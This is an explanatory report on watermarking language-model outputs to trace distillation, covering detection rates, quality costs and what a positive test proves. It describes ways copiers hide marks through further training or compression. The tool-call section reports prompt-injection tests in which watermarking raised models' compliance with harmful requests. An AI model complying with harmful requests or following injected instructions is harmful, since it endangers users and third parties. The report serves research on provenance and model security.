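|---|---|---|
| Other problems from OpenR1-Math | 100% | 49% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 74% | 49% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 14% | 13% |
| Programming | 5% | 19% |
| General conversation | 1% | 4% |

Even within maths, detection depends on the type of problem. It dropped to 14% on school word problems, even though training on harder problems had made the student models better at solving them. On programming, the older test did better, possibly because one-token windows such as "the" or a comma occur in any kind of text. With a three-token window, both tests were close to chance on programming and conversation.

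Huang, Tong and Chen (2026), in *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*, expect the same limitation for a test that needs no watermark. Their method measures how confidently the teacher predicts the suspect's answers, compared with other models. They assume the owner can write questions for the task the copier targeted, because a student's inherited traits are weaker and less stable on other tasks.

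Detection also depends on the system prompt, the instructions placed before the question. In the main experiment, the test used the same system prompt as the copier's training data, which told the model that it was a maths teacher. With a neutral prompt, the basin test detected 45% of students at a three-token window and a 0.1% false positive rate. It had detected 88% of comparable students in the temperature experiment, which used the matching prompt. An owner who has identified the copier's account can look up the prompt. Other owners have to guess it, so the 45% figure is the better guide for them.

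Testing many subjects would take a lot of computing. Each subject requires its own set of 512,000 keyed answers, or at least 260 million tokens. The 450 hours of computing covered only one subject with a 14-billion-parameter teacher, and a leading commercial model would require far more. The owner can reuse the results for every suspect until the teacher changes, with about 1.6 more hours of computing each time. Companies now release new models every few months, so an owner would need to prepare a set of answers for each important subject and each model version, or keep old versions available for later tests.

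### Compression and further training

A copier may alter the student after distillation for ordinary reasons, such as making it cheaper to run. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits, and pruning sets the smallest parameters to zero. For a three-token window and a 0.1% false positive rate, the basin test's detection rate was 80% for the original students, 85% after eight-bit quantization, and 77% after pruning 10% of the parameters. Harsher compression reduced detection, to 10% for one four-bit format, but it also reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 71% to 45%, so a copier gains little by using it to avoid detection.

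*Watermark Basins* attributes this to the geometry of the basin, because compression moved the parameters at least a thousand times further at right angles to the watermark direction than along it. This explanation is less convincing than the detection rates. A random change to three billion parameters would also be almost entirely at right angles to any one direction, so the ratio doesn't show that the mark is specially protected.

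Further training gave mixed results. The researchers tried three kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a student writes answers and training reinforces those that pass an automatic check. They also tried ordinary training on two sets of unmarked answers, one of 1,900 programming and science solutions and the other of 1,206 maths solutions in eight languages. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false positive rate.

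| Further training | Basin test, window 1 | Token test, window 1 | Basin test, window 3 | Token test, window 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, school maths | 100% | 42% | 93% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, logic puzzles | 100% | 14% | 100% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, following instructions | 100% | 57% | 100% | 0% |
| Unmarked answers, multilingual maths | 16% | 34% | 4% | 5% |
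| Unmarked answers, programming and science | 1% | 15% | 1% | 3% |

The reinforcement learning results come from only 10 to 20 students each, and the training moved their parameters by a total distance of only 0.25 at most, compared with 2.7 to 4.8 for ordinary training. Companies often run reinforcement learning for much longer, and the experiments don't show whether a mark would survive the longer training.

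Ordinary training is the more serious problem for an owner. Further training on about as many unmarked solutions as the copier had originally collected was enough to hide the mark, and the students' accuracy on GSM8K rose by 1 to 7 percentage points. With a one-token window, the older test did better than the newer one but still missed most students. Both tests failed with a three-token window. This can happen even if the copier doesn't know about the watermark, because training on several subjects in turn is a normal way to build a product.

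*Watermark Basins* nevertheless argues that these students stay in the basin. An open-weight test still detected between 82% and 100% of them at a 1% false positive rate. But the test gave the students the same solutions they had trained on, and its detection rate fell by 41 to 87 percentage points on other questions. In an appendix, the researchers accept that the result reflects memorised training answers rather than a mark that survives in the parameters.

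Sander and colleagues trained a student on data that was 10% watermarked, then trained it again on human-written conversations. The second round raised the p-value of their open-weight test only from $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$. The watermark survived further training better than in Gu and colleagues' experiments, probably in part because the test again covered far more tokens.

Studies of deliberate watermark removal, including a supplementary study in *Watermark Basins*, find that a copier who expects a watermark can hide it from tests that use only the model's text.

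### Students that learn only from scores

Both tests assume that the student trained on the teacher's text. A copier can instead have the student write its own answers and the teacher grade them, then train the student on the grades. The earlier attempt to trace copied judges with a green-list mark failed for students trained on hardly any marked text.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Radioactive Feedback*, put the mark in the grades instead. The owner picks several habits for which there are two equally good options, such as single or double quotation marks, or two standard ways of solving a programming problem. A secret code $c_j=\pm1$ determines which option the teacher prefers for habit $j$. If an answer is good enough and shows one of the options, the grade changes from $r_0$ to

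$$r=\text{clip}_{[0,R]}\big(r_0+\rho R\,c_j\,\phi_j\big),$$

where $\phi_j=\pm1$ records the option that the student used, $R$ is the highest possible grade and $\rho$ is 0.05. Clipping keeps the result between 0 and $R$. Two answers whose original grades differ by more than a tenth of the scale always keep their order, so the mark mainly decides between answers of similar quality.

Over many rounds of training, the student drifts towards the preferred options. With one habit at a time, the share of correct answers that followed the code rose by 6 to 65 percentage points, depending on the student and the questions. With four habits at once, it rose by 7.6 to 15.4 points. The habits also appeared on problem sets that the student hadn't trained on, including in one experiment that used GPT-6 Astra as the grader. To test a suspect model, the owner needs only its answers and a second model that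 identifies which option each answer uses.

The test detected all eight marked students at a nominal false positive rate of 1% and flagged none of 40 unrelated models. With only 40 models tested, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 7%. Ranking the owner's code among decoys wouldn't help much, because four habits allow only 16 codes, so the lowest possible p-value would be 1/16. The owner has to compare the suspect with a pool of unrelated models instead, and an unrelated model that happens to have all four habits could still look like a copy.

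## How much output quality does a stronger mark cost?

An owner can catch more copies by making the mark stronger, but every customer then gets answers that differ more from the model's own. For small marks, doubling the strength roughly quadruples the statistical distance between marked and unmarked answers and cuts the number of queries a test needs to about a quarter. The loss in quality for customers depends on which answers the mark changes.

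### Distance and queries

Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question with probability $p$, and the mark raises this to $p+\varepsilon$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the same measure of distance as in the student's training loss, is

$$D=(p+\varepsilon)\ln\frac{p+\varepsilon}{p}+(1-p-\varepsilon)\ln\frac{1-p-\varepsilon}{1-p}.$$

For small $x$, $\ln(1+x)$ is close to $x-x^2/2$. With this approximation, the first term becomes $\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2/2p$ and the second $-\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2/2(1-p)$. The two single $\varepsilon$s cancel and leave

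$$D\approx\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2p(1-p)}.$$

$D$ is also the average evidence in one answer. Each answer is a little more or less likely under the marked probabilities than under the unmarked ones, and $D$ is the average logarithm of that ratio when the mark is present. After $n$ independent answers the evidence averages $nD$. For the marked explanation to become 1,000 times as likely as the unmarked one, $nD$ must reach $\ln 1000\approx6.9$, so

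$$n\approx\frac{6.9}{D}\approx\frac{13.8\,p(1-p)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $p=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, $D$ is 0.0002 and the owner needs about 34,500 answers, the same number that Hoeffding's bound gave for a one-point excess of green tokens. Doubling $\varepsilon$ quadruples $D$ and cuts the number of answers to about 8,600. Here $\varepsilon$ is the shift in the suspect's answers, so if a student inherits only half of the teacher's shift, the owner needs four times as many answers.

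KL divergence measures how much the marked answers differ from the unmarked ones, but different answers aren't necessarily worse. Suppose "yes" is the right answer to a large set of questions, and the unmarked model gives it with probability $p$. If the key raises that probability by $\varepsilon$ for half of the questions and lowers it by $\varepsilon$ for the other half, the model's average accuracy is still $p$.

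### DRW's accuracy bounds

Zhao and colleagues prove two lower bounds on the accuracy of DRW, which adds a cosine to a text classifier's probabilities. The bounds assume two classes and a calibrated model. Calibrated means that if the model gives a class a probability of 0.7 for many inputs, 70% of those inputs really belong to it. For soft labels, where the customer takes the more likely class as the answer, the bound is

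$$\text{Acc}_{\text{soft}}\ \ge\ \text{Acc}-\tau\,(0.5+\varepsilon)\,\Pr\big[\,0.5-\varepsilon\le\hat p\le0.5+\varepsilon\,\big],$$

averaged over keys. $\text{Acc}$ is the unmarked model's accuracy, $\hat p$ its probability for the target class, and $\tau$ the share of queries that the owner marks.

Under DRW's formula, the marked probability is above one half exactly when $\hat p>0.5-\varepsilon\cos(\cdot)$. Since the cosine lies between −1 and 1, the mark can flip a prediction only if $\hat p$ is within $\varepsilon$ of one half. In that band, the unmarked model is right at most $0.5+\varepsilon$ of the time. Even if the marked model is always wrong there, with $\varepsilon=0.2$, $\tau=0.5$ and 5% of predictions in the band, the expected accuracy loss is at most $0.5\times0.7\times0.05$, or 1.75 percentage points.

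The real loss should be smaller, because the other class was nearly as likely and some flipped predictions will be right. If the key is independent of the correct class, flipping a prediction of 0.7 lowers its chance of being right by 40 points, from 70% to 30%, and flipping one closer to one half loses less. That limits the total loss to 1 percentage point in the same example. For small $\varepsilon$, the number of predictions in the band and the loss per flip both shrink roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon$, so the accuracy loss also shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^2$.

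For hard labels drawn at random from the marked probabilities, the bound is

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{hard}}\ \ge\ (1-\tau)\,\text{Acc}+\frac{\tau}{1+2\varepsilon}\,\mathbb E\big[\hat p^2+(1-\hat p)^2\big].$$

The last bracket is the chance that a random draw matches the true class. For $\hat p=0.9$ it is $0.81+0.01=0.82$, whereas always choosing the more likely class would be right 90% of the time. The random draw therefore lowers accuracy by eight percentage points here, even at $\varepsilon=0$. At $\varepsilon=0.2$ the accuracy on such inputs falls further, to 0.73 on average. The bound guarantees only 0.59 because it ignores the part of the added probability that goes to the correct class. An owner can limit the loss by lowering $\tau$, since this version of DRW gives unmarked queries their usual answers.

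The table gives the results measured at $\varepsilon=0.2$ and $\tau=0.5$. Scores for the first two tasks are accuracy, and scores for the other two are F1, which accounts for both missed and false labels.

| Task | Unmarked | Marked, soft labels | Marked, hard labels | Student trained on the hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.8 | 92.5 | 88.4 | 91.3 |
| MRPC | 87.0 | 86.8 | 85.8 | 86.1 |
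| Part-of-speech tagging | 90.7 | 90.7 | 90.3 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 91.3 | 91.3 | 91.0 | 87.4 |

Soft labels lose almost no accuracy, but hard labels lose 4.4 points on SST-2, a dataset of film reviews. The copier's student model is right 91.3% of the time on that dataset, while the labels it trained on, which are the ones customers receive, are right only 88.4% of the time. The student does better because training averages out many of the random errors.

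The losses in the last two rows seem too small to fit the formula. With nine classes and $\varepsilon=0.2$, if the model was certain of a label other than the target, that label keeps only 71% to 75% of the probability. Drawing labels at random should then mislabel at least a quarter of those marked words, and if half of all words carry the mark, the score should fall by far more than 0.3 points. Perhaps the experiments marked many fewer words than $\tau=0.5$ suggests. An owner should measure the loss on their own task before relying on these figures.

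Zhao and colleagues also varied the strength. On SST-2, accuracy fell by about ten points as $\varepsilon$ rose from 0 to 0.7. With soft labels, the sharp drop came after 0.5, where the band covers every possible probability and the wave can overturn even a fully confident prediction. To test detection, they built ten rankings on the named-entity task, each with ten copies and twenty innocent models, varying only the strength between rankings, from 0.02 to 0.2. Errors appeared once $\varepsilon$ fell below 0.12. A third experiment, on MRPC, varied $\tau$ instead. Marking more queries strengthened the signal in the student and lowered the teacher's accuracy. The three experiments used different tasks, so their results don't combine into a single curve.

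Accuracy also understates the loss for customers who use the probabilities themselves. At $\varepsilon=0.2$, a two-class prediction that the model is certain of can appear with any probability from 0.71 to 1. A bank that sends every payment with a fraud probability above 0.9 to its fraud team would miss many of the clearest cases, even though the predicted class never changed.

### Text that leaves few choices

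A text mark works only where the model could reasonably have written something else. *Are Watermarked Large Language Models More Prone to Hallucinations?*, a post from an MIT course on deep learning, gives the example of asking for 12 times 6. Only one answer is acceptable, so the mark either has no effect or makes the answer wrong. Much of a computer program is similar, since variable names must match earlier uses and open brackets must be closed.

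In technical terms, such passages have low entropy. For a single round of SynthID-Text's tournament, one can work out exactly how much evidence a token gives. The winning token's average score exceeds the chance level of 0.5 by

$$\tfrac14\Big(1-\sum_v p_v^2\Big).$$

If "grey" has probability 0.4 and "overcast" has 0.6, the excess is 0.12. If one token has probability 0.99 and there is only one alternative, the excess is 0.005, which is 24 times smaller. By the square law, the owner then needs nearly 600 times as many tokens of the second kind for equally strong evidence.

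A green-list bonus can extract more evidence from passages where each next token is nearly certain, but only by making the model pick wrong tokens more often. In a program of 100 tokens, each with one right choice at probability 0.99 and one wrong choice at 0.01, an unmarked model gets all 100 right 37% of the time. With $\delta=2$ and colours assigned independently at random, the average chance of the right token falls to 0.977, and the chance of getting all 100 right falls to 10%. A distortion-free mark keeps the average at 0.99.

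Dathathri and colleagues write that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain, which lowers entropy, and that learning from human feedback can have the same effect. Low temperatures and settings that exclude unlikely tokens also lower entropy. Better models may therefore leave less room for a distortion-free mark, so the owner would need more text to compensate.

### Quality on average

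Dathathri and colleagues tested SynthID-Text in its non-distortionary setting, with two candidates per match and no marking of repeated windows within an answer. Standard benchmarks and side-by-side human ratings showed no change in the models' abilities. They also compared user feedback on nearly 20 million responses in a live experiment on Google's Gemini chatbot and found no loss of quality.

A test of that size can reveal even a small change in the average. It is less likely to reveal errors that users don't notice, such as a plausible but wrong drug name, or a gain on one kind of request that offsets a loss on another.

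After Anthropic announced its own mark in August 2026, people argued publicly about what "no loss" means. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, objected to the company's statement that the mark "doesn't change the meaning, quality, or readability" of a response. Gruber argues that a writing tool must not give up any clarity or meaning to hide clues about where a text came from. Keyvan (2026), in *AI text watermarking and quality loss*, reports that many people replied by asking how one could define or measure quality, and that some argued that watermarking does not affect it at all.

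The two sides were partly making different comparisons. A distortion-free mark gives every possible next word its usual probability, averaged over keys, so there is no reason to expect worse writing on average. But with any one key, an answer will often be worded differently from the one the customer would have received without the mark, and some of these answers will be worse.

### Errors that accuracy scores miss

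In *Marking the Wrong Symptoms*, Rieff, Staab and colleagues (July 2026) tested whether marks damage medical answers, where one wrong token can change a diagnosis. They ran five text marks on 18 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and had the models explain their answers to multiple-choice questions. For a detailed audit, they set each mark to the lowest strength at which it could be detected in at least 99% of single answers, at a 1% false positive rate. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, checked the explanations for errors, and a physician checked 650 of them. The two agreed well on invented terms but only moderately on real terms used wrongly.

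The table shows the results for Phi-4-14B, one of the two models whose performance declined most on the questions from US medical licensing exams. "Right but flawed" is the share of answers that gave the right option but contained at least one error in the explanation.

| Mark | Accuracy | Right but flawed | Invented terms per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 11.4% | 0.3 |
| DipMark (distortion-free) | 80.5% | 15.0% | 0.4 |
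| Gumbel-max variant | 78.9% | 17.9% | 2.1 |
| Green list | 80.7% | 20.9% | 1.8 |
| SynthID-Text, distortionary setting | 78.2% | 26.3% | 6.9 |

The green list lowered accuracy by less than a point but nearly doubled the share of right answers with flawed explanations. The errors Rieff and colleagues found across models included "plutonium channels" for potassium channels and an antibiotic that doesn't exist.

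An experiment on three questions suggests how this happens. Rieff and colleagues had models continue partly written explanations, with and without a mark. The marked models followed misleading openings that the unmarked models rejected, and made less use of clues that would have corrected their mistakes, which lowered accuracy by 14 to 25 percentage points. If the mark changes a token at which the model commits to an interpretation, the rest of the output builds on that change.

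For SynthID-Text, these figures come from the distortionary setting, which uses more than two candidates per match. Dathathri and colleagues tested a different setting on Gemini users. The damage also varied by model. Llama-3.1-70B stayed stable under all five marks at this strength, while two medical models of the same size each broke down under at least one. With SynthID-Text, quality matched the unmarked baseline until the mark was strong enough to be detected in about 90% of single answers, then declined as the mark got stronger.

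DipMark is the most relevant mark for an owner who wants no distortion, because it leaves the average distribution unchanged. It did the least damage, but the rise in its error rate from 11.4% to 15.0% was still statistically significant. Rieff and colleagues point out that DipMark's guarantee is an average over keys and that the test used only one. A single key can bias many answers in the same way, so 2,000 answers provide less information than 2,000 independent ones would, and another key might have reduced the errors. Repeating the test with a few dozen keys would show how much of the increase is due to this key.

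Reasoning models write a long chain of thought, usually hidden, before their visible answer. Rieff and colleagues compared applying green lists to the whole output with applying them only to the visible answer. Marking the whole output made the reasoning less precise and more repetitive, and at $\delta=5$ it lengthened the output by 36% to 69%. When only the visible answer was marked, the output was as good as unmarked output on every measure they used.

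Leaving the chain of thought unmarked improves output quality with little loss of evidence of copying if the chain stays hidden, because a copier cannot train on text that the service never returns. If customers can read it, the owner must again trade quality against evidence. The students in *TextSeal* and *Watermark Basins* learned from step-by-step solutions, and leaving these unmarked would give a copier the most useful part of the output without the mark.

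### Variety across repeated answers

Customers often ask the same question several times, to choose among drafts or to check whether the answers agree. A watermark can leave the odds for each answer unchanged, averaged over keys, and still make the answers less varied. If a model solves a problem with probability 0.6, three independent attempts include at least one correct solution with probability $1-0.4^3\approx0.94$. With plain Gumbel-max sampling and one key, all three attempts are identical, so the probability stays at 0.6.

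Mistral measured the loss of variety with Self-BLEU, which scores how much a model's answers to the same prompt overlap. With 64 keyrings used equally often, two identical requests have a 1 in 64 chance of sharing a keyring. When Keyrings raised Self-BLEU by 3.3 points over unmarked text, the detector found 91% to 95% of marked 256-token answers at a target false positive rate of 0.1%. SynthID-Text and TextSeal had lower detection rates at the same loss of variety. Mistral found no significant difference between marked and unmarked output on its benchmarks for quality and for agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks).

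The developer ran these comparisons itself, and they measure how well a text can be recognised rather than a copied model. The earlier calculation with "grey" and "overcast" suggested that 64 keyrings give a student model much less of a pattern to learn than a single key, so an owner who wants to trace copies may have to accept more repetition than a chatbot's users would like.

### Tool calls and refusals

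Changing a word in a conversation usually gives an equally good sentence, but in an agent it can change which tool the model calls, or which file or account it acts on. Lasso Security's *The Provenance Tax*, published on 17 September 2026, examined this effect for SynthID-Text in its non-distortionary setting and named it "sampling drift". Lasso sells security products for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in finding such problems.

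Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Lasso*, describes the first part of the study, in which the company ran seven models at temperatures of 0.001, 0.7 and 1 on a standard benchmark that tests whether a model produces the right function call. The marked and unmarked runs used the same inputs, random seeds and batches. Six of the seven models scored lower on some tasks when marked.

The second part concerned harmful requests, with and without a prompt injection (an attacker's instructions slipped into the model's input). *Watermarking IA* (Blanco, 2026) gives figures for one model, Gemma-3-27b. Marked and unmarked runs behaved differently on 6.0% of requests without prompt injection and 23.5% with it, a measure called "churn". Across the tests, the mark raised compliance with harmful requests by up to 12.5 percentage points.

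Churn would be high even for a harmless mark, because a marked run uses different random numbers from an unmarked one. If a model has an 86% chance of refusing each request, two unmarked runs with independent random numbers will disagree on about 24% of requests ($2\times0.86\times0.14$). Lasso Security reports that on some models the mark caused more churn than a change in temperature did, but a second unmarked run with a new seed would be a more direct comparison.

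A net rise in compliance is more worrying, because the changes should cancel out over many keys. Lasso Security itself found that the effect depends on the model and the key. One possible reason is that SynthID-Text computes its seed from the last few tokens. Chat systems put the same formatting markers before every answer, so the first token of every answer may get the same seed and therefore the same bias. That token often decides whether the model refuses. Suppose a model opens its answer to a harmful request by complying 10% of the time and by refusing otherwise. One tournament round changes the 10% to 1% or 19% if the two openings have different scores, and leaves it unchanged if they have the same score. The average over keys is still 10%, but a company that drew the wrong key would have the 19% rate in every conversation.

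The lowest temperature, 0.001, offers a check on this. It turns a choice between two tokens at 50.1% and 49.9% into one at roughly 98% and 2%, so a distortion-free mark can have almost no effect on which token is chosen. If marked scores still fell noticeably at that setting, the software would be a likelier cause than the tournament.

Vaughan-Nichols considers the study's main point sound, because small differences can add up over a workflow with many steps. Nová, in *AI watermarky mohou měnit chování chatbotů*, cautions that the results don't mean a marked model is automatically less safe. Mistral later found no significant difference in agent benchmarks, which is some evidence against the study's main point, but it tested a different mark and the benchmarks mostly measure averages.

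Biased marks carry a further risk because their changes may not cancel, even over many keys. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment* (2025) gives an example in which an eight-billion-parameter Llama model refuses a harmful request when unmarked but answers it under a green list with $\delta=2$. We can't tell from one example how often this happens.

An owner could avoid part of the problem by leaving tool calls and the first few tokens of each answer unmarked. Tool calls leave the model few free choices, so the owner would lose little evidence.

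### Marking only near-ties

The marks in these text tests are strong because a detector has to find them in a single answer, but an owner who suspects copying can pool thousands of answers. By the square law, pooling 1,000 answers gives the same z-score with a shift about 32 times smaller, which reduces the KL divergence per answer to about a thousandth.

*Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, from October 2026, uses this freedom to mark fewer tokens. It considers an owner who publishes a model's parameters and wants to recognise it later behind someone else's service. Before release, the owner trains the model to imitate a green-listed version of itself in one subject area, here French text. The model then writes marked French without any special software.

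The researchers first repeated an earlier experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, using a strong bonus of $\delta=4$ and a one-token window. Accuracy on a French benchmark had fallen only from 0.64 to 0.61, which suggested little damage. But when the model wrote stories in French, their perplexity, which is high when another model finds the text surprising, rose from 4.63 to 28.27, and GPT-5's rating of them fell from 7.76 to 3.73 out of 10. With a weaker bonus of $\delta=2$, perplexity was still more than double the original, and at $\delta=1$ the test no longer reached its threshold of $z=4$ in the least favourable conditions.

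A green list gives the same bonus to every green token, including hundreds that make no sense in the context. The researchers prove that two ways of placing the bonus can have the same KL divergence and give the same evidence but differ in quality. Suppose that in a sentence about the weather, the green word "grey" has a probability of 0.20, and forty strange green adjectives have 0.005 each, also 0.20 in total. With $\delta=1$, the owner can raise "grey" to 0.40 or raise the forty strange words to 0.40 together. Both choices give the same chance of a green token and the same KL divergence from the original distribution, but the second puts a strange adjective in two in five such sentences.

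Their proposal, near-tie restriction, gives the bonus only to green tokens whose score is close to the highest one:

$$\ell_{\max}-\ell_v<\kappa,$$

where $\ell_v$ is the token's logit and $\kappa$ is a cut-off. A gap of 1 means that the top token is 2.7 times as likely. With $\kappa=1$, "grey" at 0.4 can get the bonus next to "overcast" at 0.6, because the gap is 0.41. A wrong name with a probability of 0.01 next to "Obama" at 0.99 has a gap of 4.6 and gets nothing. To choose $\kappa$, the owner measures the gap between the two best tokens at many positions and takes, for example, the value below which 30% of the gaps fall.

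To test a suspect model, the owner runs the original model over the suspect's answers and scores only the positions where the two best tokens are nearly tied. This greatly reduces the number of queries needed. If one position in ten carries the mark, scoring every position makes the excess of green tokens a tenth as large, so the test needs 100 times as many tokens as it would if every position were marked. Scoring only the marked positions needs ten times as many. The choice of positions doesn't use the key, so an innocent model still has the usual share of green tokens.

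At $\delta=4$ on Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers compared near-tie placement with random placement of the same total probability, so both versions had the same strength and the same KL divergence. With the 30% cut-off, near-tie placement raised perplexity by 2% and random placement by 11%. With the 50% cut-off, the increases were 4% and 25%. The unrestricted green list had raised perplexity sixfold.

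The gain depends on pooling tokens from many answers. With only 256 scored tokens, the mark with the 30% cut-off stayed below the threshold, so it would often fail as a label for a single text, but it passed as the number of tokens grew. In the main experiments, the owner sent 1,000 queries and received answers of up to 200 tokens. The owner judged each mark by its lowest average z-score after changes such as compression, a different temperature and further training. Near-tie marking gave better combinations of detection and text quality on all four models, which had between three and nine billion parameters.

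Other methods limit the loss of quality in related ways. SWEET adds the bonus only at positions with high entropy, and MorphMark adjusts the size of the bonus to the total probability of the green list. Both improved on the plain green list in these experiments, and both improved further when combined with the near-tie rule. Xu and colleagues' method, which uses a second model to predict what a student will learn, also makes its largest changes to likely tokens.

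A student model may learn a sparse mark more easily than a faint one spread over every token, because a very small shift has little effect on the training loss. An owner can detect a small excess of marked choices in the student's answers by making more queries, but not if the student never learned the pattern. Near-tie marking keeps the shift large at the positions it uses. But so far the evidence comes from owners training their own models on the full marked probabilities. A copier usually has only the text, and would see far fewer marked choices per answer than with an ordinary green list.

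## What does a positive test prove about who copied what?

A positive test shows that a suspect model's outputs depend on the owner's key. An owner who wants to accuse a competitor needs a longer chain of inference:

1. The suspect's outputs depend on the key.
2. So the suspect learned from marked text.
3. So its maker took that text from the owner's service.
4. So the maker broke a contract or infringed a right.

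The statistics support only the first claim. Zhao and colleagues write that DRW's watermark can serve as "legal evidence" of ownership. It may, but a court would need other evidence for the remaining claims.

### How often a flagged model is really a copy

The probability that a flagged model is a copy depends on how common copies are as well as on the test's false positive rate, so a false positive rate of 0.1% doesn't make it 99.9%.

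Suppose an owner audits 10,000 models, of which 1% are copies, with a test that detects 79% of copies and flags 0.1% of innocent models. (These were the basin test's rates for a one-token window.) The test flags 79 of the 100 copies and about 10 of the 9,900 innocent models. The probability that a flagged model is a copy is

$$\frac{0.01\times0.79}{0.01\times0.79+0.99\times0.001}\approx0.89,$$

so about one accusation in nine would be false. The table shows how this changes under other assumptions.

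| Share of copies among audited models | Copies detected | Innocent models flagged | Flagged model is a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79% | 0.1% | 89% |
| 1% | 45% (basin test, window 3) | 0.1% | 82% |
| 1% | 1.3% (token test, window 3) | 0.1% | 12% |
| 1% | 79% | 0.5% (an unlucky key) | 61% |
| 0.1% | 79% | 0.1% | 44% |
| 50% | 79% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The last row covers an owner who already has good reason to suspect one particular company, for example from account records. The same test result is far more convincing in that case than in a sweep of the whole market. These figures are averages over all flagged models, and a suspect with a p-value of $10^{-12}$ is much more likely to be a copy than one that barely crossed the threshold.

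### Marked output without training

Training on marked text is the usual reason for a model's outputs to depend on the key, but a service can also return marked text without training on it. It might forward customers' requests to the teacher and pass the answers off as its own. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarises a report in The Hacker News, lists silent rerouting of customer requests to Claude among the methods Anthropic described. A service that searches the web may also quote pages that contain marked text.

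With open-weight access, the owner can rule out both explanations by running the suspect on a computer with no internet connection. With black-box access, the owner can use the strength of the mark as a clue. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, Gumbel-max sampling with a four-token window left an unmistakable mark in 200 tokens of the teacher's text but no clear trace in 200 tokens of a student's. A suspect whose short answers carry the mark at full strength is therefore probably relaying the teacher's text, which may well break the teacher's terms of use but isn't distillation.

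### Marked text in public

The weakest step is inferring that a student trained on marked text got that text by querying the owner's service. When CosWM and DRW appeared, the equivalent inference for a classifier's probabilities was fairly safe. Hardly anyone publishes those probabilities, so a student that had learned from them had almost certainly got them by sending queries. People do publish text, so a student can learn from marked text without querying the service.

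Since August 2026, new Claude models have marked their text for customers worldwide. According to Android Authority's *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* (2026), the marks stay in copied text and can survive some editing. Customers put this text into web pages, manuals and forum posts, which other companies collect to train models. Anthropic's list of marked models now has at least 16 entries, so the amount of marked text is large and growing.

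A small amount of marked web text is unlikely to make a black-box test wrongly flag a model as a copy. If 1% of the relevant training data carries the mark, the owner needs about 10,000 times as many tokens to detect it as when all of the data is marked. With a three-token window, the basin test failed to detect the mark when 10% of the data carried it.

Other cases are harder to tell apart from copying:

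- **Public collections.** Someone collects 2,000 marked maths solutions and publishes them as a dataset. A company that trains on the dataset gets the same data as a copier who queried the service, and so the same mark.
- **Resellers.** According to ClawBeat, some labs bought transcripts of users' conversations from third parties. The buyer may know exactly where the text came from without ever having had an account.
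- **Students of students.** A marked student writes text that carries a weaker version of the mark. If each student learns half of the shift in its training data, a model trained on the first student's output has a quarter of the original shift. The owner can still detect it with four times as many queries as the first student required.

Open-weight tests are more likely to pick up accidental exposure. Sander and colleagues used one to detect marked text that made up 5% of the training data, and a large model may be trained on far more marked text in total than any of their student models were. One per cent of a ten-trillion-token training set is 100 billion tokens, about 600 times the amount Gu and colleagues used. As marked text accumulates, more innocent models will contain some trace of it. Decoy keys don't help, because the real key did influence the training data.

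It is better to compare the suspect with other models of the same age that trained on the same public web. If they all show a faint trace of the mark and the suspect shows a strong one, web pages are unlikely to explain the difference. The owner can also test the suspect on answers that the service sent to a particular account and that were never public. If the suspect shows more of the mark on those answers than on new answers to similar questions, it probably trained on them, though a reseller may still have passed them on.

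### A separate key for each customer

An owner could try to close this gap by giving each customer a different key, and so a different watermark. Zhao and colleagues point out that DRW allows this because it can generate keys as it goes along. If a suspect model carries customer 417's watermark, the owner knows which account received the text.

DAWN also links its marks to customers, but uses the same key for every customer. Since customers send different queries, each one receives a different set of altered answers, and Szyller and colleagues register that set under the customer's name.

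Anthropic has promised not to identify customers through its watermark, and states that neither the watermark nor its key contains anything that would reveal a user, an organisation or a conversation. This protects people who publish text written with Claude, since a watermark that could identify a copier could also identify the author of an anonymous article. It also means that a positive test for this watermark can't identify an account.

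Individual keys also work badly against the kind of copying companies reported in 2026. A copier who spreads 16 million queries over 24,000 accounts collects about 670 answers under each key, so any one key marks only 0.004% of the training data. The owner would also have to test 24,000 keys, and with a Bonferroni correction each test would need a p-value of about $2\times10^{-6}$. At the 27 minutes per key that *Watermark Basins* reports, generating the reference answers would take 450 days on one graphics processor, before adding decoys.

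It might be more practical to give a group of accounts that seem to be working together a single key of their own. Their answers would all carry the same mark, and ordinary customers wouldn't spread it across the web. Xu and colleagues' plan to mark only suspicious requests would have a similar benefit. Neither method proves who was behind the accounts. If a customer's answers leak or are published, the key identifies that customer, not whoever trained on the answers.

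### Accusers who choose their evidence

So far we have assumed that the owner is honest, but a dishonest owner can make a model that isn't a copy look like one by choosing evidence that fits the claim.

The easiest way to frame an innocent model is to pick the key after seeing the model's outputs. Among a million random keys, about one will give the model a p-value of one in a million or less, and trying another key for a green-list mark takes very little computation. Triggers have the same weakness. Szyller and colleagues explain that an accuser who knows two models can look for inputs on which they disagree, then present the suspect's answers to those inputs as a planted watermark, which the suspect will match on every input.

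Publishing a dated commitment to the evidence before the suspect model exists prevents this, but not every false claim. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prepared false evidence without access to the future suspect. They used adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause a model to give a wrong answer. The accuser trains a model, finds adversarial examples for it, and registers them with their wrong answers as a secret trigger set. A competitor's later model is likely to give the same wrong answers, because independently trained models often make the same mistakes on these inputs.

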